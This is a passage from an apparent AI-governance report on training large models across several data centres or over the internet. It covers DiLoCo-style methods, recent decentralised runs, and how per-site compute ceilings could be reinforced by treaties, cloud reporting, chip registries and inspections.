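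Transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back, matter more. A link of 6 petabits a second needs 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits, with a transceiver at each end, so the ring needs about 345,000 transceivers. Epoch AI's total covers only fibre and switches. The network would stay below 1% of construction cost only if each transceiver cost less than about $1,400. At an assumed $5,000 each, the network would cost $2.1 billion, or 2.4% of construction cost and 0.9% of the cost of buildings and racks together. Epoch AI's conclusion that the network is a minor expense still holds, but its figure of "under 1%" of construction cost is probably too low.

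### What companies have done

Developers routinely train leading models across several buildings at one location. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its Muse models in New Albany, Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings work as one machine. The main training runs of Muse Wonder spent more than 85% of their time on useful work. Most definitions of a facility would count these buildings as a single site.

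Google has trained over somewhat greater distances. Patel and colleagues report that it trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centres. In 2024 it was upgrading the fibre between three campuses around Omaha, about 24 kilometres apart, and a fourth in Lincoln, about 80 kilometres away. Epoch AI describes the later Gemini 2.5 run as split between nearby buildings, and estimates that it used 2 to 20 groups of 8,960 TPUs each.

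*Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from China, is the clearest account of a production run on separate clusters. It describes training a model of 100 billion parameters for 33 days on up to nine clusters, with more than 10,000 accelerators between them. Each cluster trained its own copy of the model for many steps, then exchanged results with a central server when it was ready, so the fast clusters didn't have to wait for the slow ones. This coordination took less than 6% of the training time. One newly built cluster had 31 of the 41 failures, and the design let the others keep training without it.

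The nine clusters had a combined peak of about 3,300 H100-equivalents, and none had more than 500. Each was less than a twentieth of the size that *A Narrow Path* would allow. At 35% utilisation, 33 days of training would come to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That total is three times the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement but only about 1/150 of the compute used to train Grok 4, so the run is weak evidence of how the method would work for a leading model.

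In 2025 Nvidia tested training over a much longer distance. It trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then again with half of the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. The chips at each site first combined their own gradients, then the two sites exchanged the results in small pieces during the calculation. Utilisation fell only from 51% to 49%, and the two sites together ran at over 96% of the single site's speed, even though a message took 21 milliseconds to go there and back, twice the theoretical minimum for that distance.

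Microsoft built its long-distance network to split training runs between sites at full scale. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* presents the two Fairwater sites as able to work on a single job, but does not name any model trained across both. OpenAI has trained models with the same network protocol at both Abilene and Fairwater, but that doesn't mean a single run used both sites.

The network's bandwidth looks ample for current models. If one run could use the full 400 terabits a second, the gradients of a one-trillion-parameter model would cross in 0.04 seconds. The gradients of Epoch AI's hypothetical model would take 2.9 seconds, which is 60% of the time its sites spend on each batch.

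Other companies now sell or advertise similar links. Google Cloud says it can join more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), from the service's storage supplier, puts the link's bandwidth at 136 terabits a second and its round trip at 0.9 milliseconds, close to the limit set by the speed of light in fibre. A company may therefore be able to train across two sites without owning a long-distance network.

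| Example | Distance | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse | One location | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Production |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Nearby buildings | 18,000 to 180,000 TPUs (estimate) | Production |
| Li and colleagues | Nine clusters | Over 10,000 accelerators | Production |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-4 | About 1,000 km | 3,072 GPUs | Test |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | Wisconsin to Georgia | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Network in operation, no model named |
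| WhiteFibre | 83 km | 136 terabits a second | On sale |

Companies have demonstrated training over long distances and with large GPU counts separately, but no published run combines 100,000 or more GPUs with hundreds of kilometres between sites. Nothing in the Nvidia result suggests a physical obstacle, though engineering problems at 100,000 GPUs are often ones that nobody saw at 3,000.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a less encouraging result for a small model trained across three supercomputers of different types. Communication took only 6% of the time, but the model had a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for one trained at a single site. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The three sites synchronised only once every 1,000 steps. Sites with fast private fibre can synchronise at every step, which avoids this drop in quality.

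### How many sites a ceiling would require

A ceiling of 1 gigawatt per site would not affect Epoch AI's design, because its largest site has 779 megawatts. A ceiling of 500 megawatts would affect six of the 23 sites, which exceed it by a total of 625 megawatts, so two more sites would be enough to take the excess.

If a company instead built every site up to the ceiling, it would need 10, 20 or 100 sites for a 10-gigawatt run, depending on the ceiling (or 8, 15 or 74 if the ceiling applied only to IT power). The network estimates in the table assume that the sites stay in the same part of the United States, where the length of the shortest route through all of them grows roughly with the square root of their number. The costs include transceivers at $5,000.

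| Ceiling per site | Sites | Length of ring | Delay from distance and switches | Total synchronisation time | Network cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 10 | 3,200 km | 16 ms | 208 ms | $1.0 billion |
| 500 MW | 20 | 4,500 km | 23 ms | 215 ms | $1.9 billion |
| 100 MW | 100 | 10,000 km | 53 ms | 245 ms | $8.6 billion |

Even with 100 sites, synchronisation would add only about 5% to the length of the run. The cost of the links rises faster than the delay, because each link needs its own switches and transceivers whatever its length, but at $8.6 billion it would still be under 4% of the cost of the buildings and racks. Smaller sites would probably also cost more per megawatt to build and staff.

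The smallest site for which this design works is about 100 megawatts. Such a site would have about 510 racks, whose network ports can carry a total of 14.7 petabits a second, and the two links to its neighbours would use 12 petabits a second of that. Special equipment could roughly halve the load on the racks. Under the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, the same run would need about 930 sites with some 55 racks each, and their ports could not fill links of 6 petabits a second. Even if the racks used every port for the ring, synchronisation would take about 1.6 seconds and could lengthen the run by a third. Epoch AI notes that a run on more than 1,000 sites would require a different approach to bandwidth and delay.

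A run of today's size would need far fewer sites. Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of IT power, which a company could divide into 13 sites of 100 megawatts or less.

How often failures occur depends mainly on the number of chips. Meta's latest rate is one interruption for every 54,000 GPU-hours, so 3.7 million GPUs would have one about every 53 seconds, whether they were on one campus or a hundred. A run that stopped completely each time would make no progress, so the chips would have to restart in separate groups, as in the Meta method described earlier.

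*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, models the benefit. DiLoCo is a training method in which groups of chips train separately for many steps before exchanging updates, and the new version also lets the other groups continue when one fails. With 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year, the simulated system does useful work 40% of the time as one group and 86% as 16 groups. Meta's chips fail about a sixth as often, so 3.7 million of them would behave roughly like 600,000 in Google's model, which do useful work 69% of the time as one group and 96% as 16.

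Many separate sites make convenient groups, and the gain from grouping could be larger than the 5% lost to synchronisation. But an operator could get the same gain by dividing a single campus into groups, and distance only adds links that can fail. If each long link worked 99.9% of the time, all the links in a ring of 10 would be working 99% of the time, and all the links in a ring of 100 about 90% of the time. After one break, the sites could send data the other way around the ring, but more slowly.

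A per-site ceiling of 100 megawatts or more would make a very large run somewhat slower and more expensive for a large company with its own fibre, but would not prevent it. The ceiling would be a greater obstacle for developers who could not obtain dozens of sites.

### Why companies still prefer one campus

Developers nevertheless put as much computing capacity as they can in one place. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, but it trained the later GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Companies would have little reason to look for gigawatt sites if the distance between sites had no drawbacks.

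Part of the reason is that a synchronised run moves at the speed of its slowest part. Patel and colleagues note that one chip running 10% slower delays all the others by 10%. In a run by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, a few slow chips gradually reduced utilisation from 40% to 30% before engineers removed them. Finding such faults, saving copies of the model and scheduling the work are all harder when the chips are spread across several states.

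Permits are another obstacle. A company with 20 sites must follow 20 sets of local rules, find skilled workers in each place and get permission to dig between the sites. Patel and colleagues note that permits and trenches account for much more of the cost of a new route than the fibre does. Microsoft reduced this problem by reusing some cables it had bought years earlier.

Epoch AI adds that a single campus leaves more freedom to change training methods. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but a future method that needs much more communication might work only on a campus. A company spending tens of billions of dollars on buildings has good reason to keep the option of using such a method. If one appeared, a per-site ceiling would also become much more restrictive.

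The arguments for splitting a training run between sites are mostly about electricity. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build transmission lines for one customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could take another 76 gigawatts of data centres if those centres reduced their consumption for 22 hours a year. Splitting can also reduce the number of network switches needed. Li and colleagues calculate that one cluster of 10,000 accelerators needs about 400, while ten clusters of 1,000 need 240 in total.

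Epoch AI expects companies to secure the largest sites they can and to join several only when they have no other choice, which would probably happen above 10 gigawatts. Microsoft says it has already had to join sites at a much smaller size. A ceiling on the size of a single site would force every other company to do the same.

Changes in training are also making it easier to split a run between sites. *TensorHub* (2026) tests reinforcement learning across two data centres, where one generates the model's attempts and the other updates the model. When every GPU fetched the updated model over the long link, each waited 7.8 seconds. When only two GPUs fetched it and passed it on to the rest, those two waited 2.5 seconds and the others hardly at all. If reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, developers will lose less and less by using several sites.

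## Can large models be trained over ordinary internet connections?

Most people and small organisations that might pool their computers have no private fibre. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 batches to train. With ordinary data parallelism over home connections, exchanging 32-bit gradients would take eight days per batch, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

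Researchers have developed training methods that require far less communication between machines. Volunteers and small companies have used them to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, though with about a thousandth of the compute used to train a leading model.

### How DiLoCo works

Most internet-based runs use some version of DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated averaging, an older technique in which many devices train copies of a model and average them from time to time. It works like this:

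1. Several groups of chips start with identical copies ("replicas") of the model. Each group gets its own share of the training data.
2. Each group trains its replica alone for a fixed number of steps, often between 30 and 500. It uses AdamW, a standard optimiser (a rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters).
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient, and it records the combined effect of all the local steps.
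4. The groups average their pseudo-gradients.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model.
6. Every group replaces its replica with the shared model and starts again.

With M replicas, steps 3 to 5 are

**Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)**

**θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)**

Here θ_old is the shared model at the last synchronisation and θ_m is replica m after its local steps. If the outer optimiser just subtracted Δ, the new model would be the plain average of the replicas. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward and gives much better models than plain averaging.

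In the original experiment, training with eight replicas did as well as fully synchronised training on a standard collection of web text, with 500 times less communication. The same reduction would cut the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to about ten.

The method has little theory behind it. A pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the case for treating it as one rests on experiments. The replicas also drift apart between synchronisations, and adding replicas makes them drift in more directions.

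### Sending less data and waiting less

DiLoCo reduces the total data exchanged, but each exchange still involves the whole model at once, so the chips have to wait unless the link is fast. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments that synchronise at different times. The chips also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late, which hardly affects quality if the delay is short. Epoch AI estimates that this method reduces the bandwidth a site needs about 100-fold when pseudo-gradients are also cut to 4 bits per number.

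Compression can further reduce the amount of data sent. Quantisation cuts each number from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both lose information, so developers add "error feedback", in which each group stores what it did not send and adds it to the next update.

SparseLoCo, a method that combines all of these with DiLoCo, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each. Every change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so the saving is

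**(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146**

If this worked together with 500 local steps, the ten years of communication in the DeepSeek example would shrink to about four weeks. Nobody has tested that combination on such a large model, and the estimate leaves out the extra time a group needs to download separate updates from many others.

All these methods still make fast groups wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes the wait by keeping the shared model in a central program, the "syncer", which runs on ordinary processors. Each group trains continuously and exchanges fragments of the model with the syncer in the background. The syncer needs updates from only a minimum number of groups, as few as one, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data.

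Updating a model without waiting for slower groups of chips can make the model worse. Google's team trained a model of 2 billion parameters on eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it waited for only one, this rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short "grace window", during which the syncer collects any other updates that are nearly ready, raised the score to 37.0 without idle time.

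The design also suits computers that are available only part of the time. In another test, four groups of chips trained throughout and twelve more joined intermittently. Training took 38% less time than with the four groups alone, while ordinary data parallelism with the same extra chips saved only 20%. When just one extra group joined, ordinary data parallelism got slower because training had to stop and reorganise.

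The Google experiments trained models with up to 9 billion parameters and matched ordinary training at every size. But they ran over data-centre networks with simulated failures, so they are better evidence about unreliable chips than about slow home connections.

### What extra replicas cost

The most careful measurements of the drop in quality come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo, which synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows how DiLoCo changed the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

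| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as models get larger. One replica saves no communication, but it does slightly better than ordinary training because of the outer momentum. With four replicas, the penalty was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion, so the improvement with size may be levelling off. (Charles and colleagues tuned the smaller models extensively but used predicted settings for the largest ones, which could also explain it.)

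These percentages look tiny, but loss falls very slowly as compute rises. Charles and colleagues fit their results with

**loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)**

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. Going from one replica to eight raises the loss by 2.4%. To make up for that, the model would need 28% more parameters. In these experiments the training data grew in proportion to the model, so the compute would rise by 1.28², or about 1.6 times. Epoch AI reads the same results as equivalent to training with 1.5 times less compute.

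Epoch AI extends its estimate to 10,000 replicas and gets a sixfold penalty, while the formula gives almost ninefold. Neither number is reliable, because the experiments stopped at eight replicas and the formula ignores the fact that the penalty shrinks in larger models. But a penalty of this size would matter a lot to a network that already has much less compute than its competitors.

Synchronising less often also raises the loss, though less so for large models, and may be the only way to train them over slow links without heavy compression. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, a 405-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary data parallelism needed 126.5 gigabits a second between sites to spend half its time computing. With DiLoCo and 300 local steps between synchronisations, it needed 0.7 gigabits a second, still more than ten times a typical home upload speed.

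Newer methods are designed to reduce the penalty for having many replicas. In *SPICE* (2026), each participant exchanges a few parameters with many others instead of many parameters with a few others. When bandwidth is tight, this improves quality and limits how much quality falls as replicas are added.

### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants |
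|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved only |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Open to anyone; up to 20 contributors at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Open to anyone; 330 nodes |

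The compute figures are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Covenant-72B used the most compute of the runs with published figures. It was trained using SparseLoCo with 30 local steps (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026, *Covenant-72B*). At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 per round.

An open run has to guard against participants who submit useless or copied work to collect rewards. In Covenant-72B, which paid rewards through the Bittensor blockchain, a validator program tested whether each update improved the model on a small sample of data. If an update helped more on random data than on the data its sender was supposed to use, the sender got a negative score. The system also scaled the updates so that no participant could dominate the average.

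The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on several common-sense tests. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark calls it a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. So low-communication training can produce a competent model of this size, but one about two years behind the leading models.

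Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes in each round and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The INTELLECT-1 run reached 82% with a much smaller model. But the link speeds they give, 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, look too low for communication to finish in 70 seconds. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits a second. Downloading 19 others at 500 megabits a second would take another ten minutes. Either the participants had connections of several gigabits a second, or they were computing closer to 60% of the time. The run would have been possible in both cases, but only the slower speeds resemble an ordinary internet connection.

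The run is also relevant to proposals to limit bandwidth between groups of chips. Each participant uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent 32-bit gradients at every step, or 2,200 times less than with 16-bit gradients. These savings approach the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart guessed. Their proposed limit of 1 megabit per second would still have been effective, because each upload would have taken more than four hours.

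Every participant had to hold a complete replica of the model, so the participant with the least memory limits the model's size. Each therefore needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* prices at around $50 an hour. Twenty of these eight-GPU servers amount to about 360 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what *A Narrow Path* would allow at a single site.

Pluralis-8B avoided the memory problem by splitting the model into seven stages, so that each computer held only one. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe compressing the data passed between stages about 100-fold and synchronising a small part of the parameters in the background. Most of the nodes used consumer GPUs. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, but the model ended up close to one trained centrally.

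Avraham and colleagues put the run's efficiency at 63% of a conventional H100 cluster's, which is impressive given the connections. But the network's total output was small. It processed 170,000 tokens a second, which works out to about 9 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, as much as 25 H100s at 35% utilisation.

Other projects involve larger models. Macrocosmos describes Orion-100B as distributed pretraining at the scale of a hundred billion parameters. If all of these are active for every token, the model would need about 800 billion tokens to match the compute of Covenant-72B. DiLoCoX, an earlier project, had 107 billion parameters, but its developers trained the model only partially and used software to simulate a network of 1 gigabit per second (Clark 2025, *Import AI 418*), so it does not count as a completed internet run.

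Bittensor participants have planned a trillion-parameter run on the network that produced Covenant-72B, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). If all parameters were active and the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the experiments by Charles and colleagues, the run would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 250 times the compute of Covenant-72B. The network would have to grow far larger or train the model on much less data.

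### Reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, most participants only run the model and send back text, so a slow upload connection is enough. Sending them updated copies of the model is harder. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes over two hours to download at 60 megabits per second.

Developers get around this by letting participants use a slightly outdated model, often two to five updates old, so they can keep working while new copies are in transit. Epoch AI identifies Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 as the largest decentralised run of this kind as of late 2025. More than 800 nodes produced attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, and a smaller set of computers trained the model on those attempts.

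The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training, partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that all got the same score. A model cannot learn from such groups which approach works better. Discarding them meant that generating attempts, which is easy to spread across machines, made up even more of the total work.

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing model. Reinforcement learning over the internet can therefore improve an already-trained model, but the initial training still needs one of the harder methods. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster.

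### Could internet-based runs catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as Grok 4. But their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after

**log(1,000) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years**

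Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which would be mid-2031.

The 20-fold rate partly reflects a very small starting point, and recent growth looks slower. Training compute rose about eightfold between the INTELLECT-1 report of December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026. That is roughly fivefold a year, no faster than for leading models, so on these figures decentralised training is not catching up. However, two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and a successful trillion-parameter run would change it.

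Epoch AI is optimistic about the technical side and expects that bandwidth won't be the main limit any time soon. It has doubts about whether networks training over the internet can gather enough chips, and it uses two earlier networks to estimate how large they could become.

The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computing time to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. In 100 days, a network of that size could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4's. That rate is modest by the standard of current AI sites. About 2,500 H100s could match it at peak speed, and Colossus 2 has about 600 times as many.

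Bitcoin suggests a higher limit because it pays its participants. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion. That sum would be enough to build an AI site of roughly a gigawatt and train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train AI models, so the comparison is only about money. If leading runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would pass this level in little more than a year.

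From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that longer training runs could raise the total increase in training compute to 50- to 5,000-fold. Fast growth could then last another three to six years. Only the upper part of the range for training compute would reach the level of leading models in 2025, and leading models will use more compute by then.

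Current networks are also smaller than they may appear. Epoch AI puts the effective rate of the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 1/300 of a leading data centre's. At that rate, the run would have taken six days. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply that it took about 80 days, at a rate of only 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That would be less than 1/4,000 of the data centre's rate.

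Much of the world's AI computing capacity may sit idle for long periods, but decentralised projects can reach only part of it, and using it costs money. At $50 an hour per participant, an 80-day run with 20 participants costs about $2 million. A run with a thousand times the compute would cost $2 billion at the same price, before any penalty for extra replicas. A company with that much money can build a more efficient data centre, so Epoch AI expects that mainly smaller firms will continue to train models over the internet.

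It therefore predicts that these projects will not catch up this decade, but will not fall very far behind either, because chips and algorithms keep improving for everyone. Rules that depend on finding large data centres would not cover models trained over such networks. If the compute used in the largest internet-based training run keeps growing fivefold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it will pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028. At 20-fold a year, it would do so in spring 2027.

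## Which further rules would make a per-site limit bind?

A limit on each site controls only one of the quantities that determine how much training a developer can do:

**training compute = number of sites × rate per site × utilisation × time**

A site at the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, about 10,000 H100s, performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation. Seventeen such sites could match the training compute of Grok 4, ignoring losses from working at a distance. The ceiling therefore limits total training compute only if extra sites are scarce or costly, or if the rules count them together. Cost alone will not stop large companies with their own fibre, which can join 100-megawatt sites quite cheaply.

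The further rules a treaty needs depend on whom it has to restrain. A company that obeys the letter of the treaty may openly build twenty sites just below the limit, and only a better definition will stop it. If a company breaks the treaty by hiding chips or lying about who uses them, governments have to detect the violation. Violations by a state are harder to detect, because the state controls the police, courts and records that would normally expose a company on its territory.

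### Counting sites together

One option is to treat linked sites as a single site. Operators would have to declare their cables, and the treaty would need to set the bandwidth at which two sites count as one. This would cover a compliant company that trains over private fibre, but not training over slow links. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets its threshold at 25 gigabits a second. At the upload speeds reported for Covenant-72B, all twenty participants together would have used less than a tenth of that. The draft also covers slower links if the chips work on a joint job, but to enforce this, inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing as well as which cables connect them.

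MIRI's draft also requires each country to submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips and the links between them. Inspectors could use it to ask why two small sites share a very large cable, but it would not show what the cable carries. A developer may not need to build a new cable either, because the United States has a great deal of unused "dark fibre" that companies could use for training, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Declaring links mainly restrains companies that already obey the rules, though others would have to make false written declarations.

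Another option is to limit the total computing capacity each company owns across all its sites. Inspectors would need ownership records, including those of subsidiaries, but no information about cables. But the owner and the user of a site are often different companies. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 and 2, which together have about 1.76 million H100-equivalents, and Amazon owns New Carlisle, which has 0.82 million. Anthropic is a main outside user of all three. Counting by owner would divide this capacity between two companies, while counting by customer could assign up to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents to Anthropic.

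A limit on each customer's total computing fits the purpose better, since a cloud company with a thousand unrelated customers is not training one enormous model. It fails if a customer rents under several names, or if several companies pool their allowances for a joint model. To cover joint projects, the treaty would have to add up the computing used for each model, which amounts to a limit on training compute. MIRI's draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, however many sites take part. With a training limit in place, the per-site limit mainly makes that limit easier to enforce.

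The draft also has a clause against avoidance, which bars countries from breaking up or concealing clusters to escape registration, rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or keeping chips in too many places to monitor. If the treaty's technical body asks, countries must move their chips into fewer facilities. A treaty with a ceiling could not copy this clause unchanged, because owners of clusters above the ceiling would have to break them up to comply. It could instead let owners divide their clusters but require them to declare every part.

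### Compute structuring

A developer could divide a training run among several cloud providers so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", the AI equivalent of "structuring" cash, in which someone hides a large sum from the authorities by paying it into several bank accounts in amounts too small for the banks to report. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP.

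The parts can run one after another or at the same time. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider the sequential version the most straightforward, because the developer only has to pass a partly trained model from one provider to the next. Sequential splitting defeats a threshold based on each job's total compute, but not a limit on a site's computing rate, because only one site works at a time and the run takes as long as it would have at a single site. Only parallel splitting helps the developer get around a site limit, and it requires the harder methods of distributed training.

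Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* makes the sceptical case. The American government was then considering rules that would require data centres to verify the identity of customers who trained large models. The essay argues that if the rules applied above a certain amount of computing per facility, anyone who wanted to avoid them could learn from the text how small to keep each facility's share.

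Investigators catch people who split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules by comparing records across accounts. Cloud companies could use a similar method to detect training runs split across sites. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, finds this relatively straightforward when one provider owns all the data centres involved, since it can see activity at each of them. Detecting a run split among several providers would require them to share data, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and possibly antitrust law.

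Seferis and Fist propose that providers record the hardware, duration and network traffic of each job, check who their customers are, and report large jobs to a central body under anonymous identifiers. They think detection is probably practical because fewer than ten providers can host a leading training run and already collect most of the data. They aim to slow evasion rather than prevent it entirely. Developers normally want a model within 18 months, so they count the method as a success if an evader would need three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. They see politics as the main obstacle, because the United States, the EU and China would all have to take part.

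*Governing Through the Cloud* also argues that there may be too few providers for a developer to evade a threshold by dividing a run among them. If the threshold is slightly above the compute of today's leading models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, the developer would need more than ten providers. This argument is good for thresholds near the frontier but weak for low ones, because a developer who wants to exceed a low threshold only slightly needs just two providers.

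Cloud reporting has two further weaknesses. Providers have to recognise training when they see it, usually without looking at the customer's code. Ansari cites classifiers that identify AI training with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, but finds no systematic tests against customers who try to mislead them. If customers can disguise training, the defence against structuring collapses, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out. (The same paper notes a physical constraint that helps the monitors. Training includes a backward pass, which computes corrections to the model and takes about twice as many operations as running it forward, so it uses more energy.)

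The other weakness of reporting by providers is that companies such as Google and Meta, which own the data centres and chips they train on, have no independent provider to report them. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that close partners, such as a developer and the cloud company that invests in it, have unusually strong reasons to file false reports together. If only some countries require reporting, customers who rent can do so elsewhere.

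### Following the chips

A registry of AI chips records each chip's owner and any transfer or scrapping, so it avoids most questions about sites and cables. Rahman considers it especially effective against distributed training. Splitting a run among many places makes it less efficient, so the developer needs more chips in total and would have to falsify more entries to hide them.

Location checks would show whether a chip is where the registry lists it. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. If many chips stopped replying, that would also be a warning sign.

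Ansari rates registries and software-based location checks as "near-term", but finds that versions built into the hardware still need research. Many chips already in use lack the necessary firmware, and Rahman expects them to lack it for the rest of their lives. Smuggled chips and any that a state secretly made for itself would be missing from the registry.

A registry also makes random inspection possible. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, describes a scheme in which chips regularly save a snapshot of what they are training and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. It proves that a developer cannot reduce the chance of detection by dividing a run among more chips for less time each. If a forbidden run leaves snapshots on 100 of 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 100 chips, they have about a 63% chance of finding at least one snapshot. If the developer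 uses 200 chips for half as long and each still saves a snapshot, the chance rises to 87%. If snapshots are so rare that only half of the 200 chips save one, the chance stays at 63%. The proof assumes that inspectors can sample every chip the developer might use, but they cannot sample chips missing from the registry.

The case for tracking chips is strongest where few companies own them. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about distributed training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even counting chips spread across several locations, so a government can track their chip purchases wherever the chips end up. A secret network of substantial sites would also need long fibre routes, which are hard to build unnoticed.

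This is convincing for the largest runs, because distributed training spreads chips across sites without reducing the number required, as Kryś and colleagues stress. It is less convincing for strict limits. The world has roughly 32 million H100-equivalents, so a registry that missed 1% of them would miss 320,000, or 32 times what *A Narrow Path* would allow at one site. Most of those chips would presumably be scattered among owners with no common purpose, but a small fraction held by someone willing to break the rule would be enough to break it. Transformer also reports that reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between chips, could weaken the argument about fibre.

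### Whistleblowers and inspections

A distributed project needs people to buy, install and repair equipment at every site, and any of them could report it. Rahman suggests copying the American Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The US Senate has passed a bill to do the same for violations of AI chip export controls, and Rahman would extend the idea to unauthorised training.

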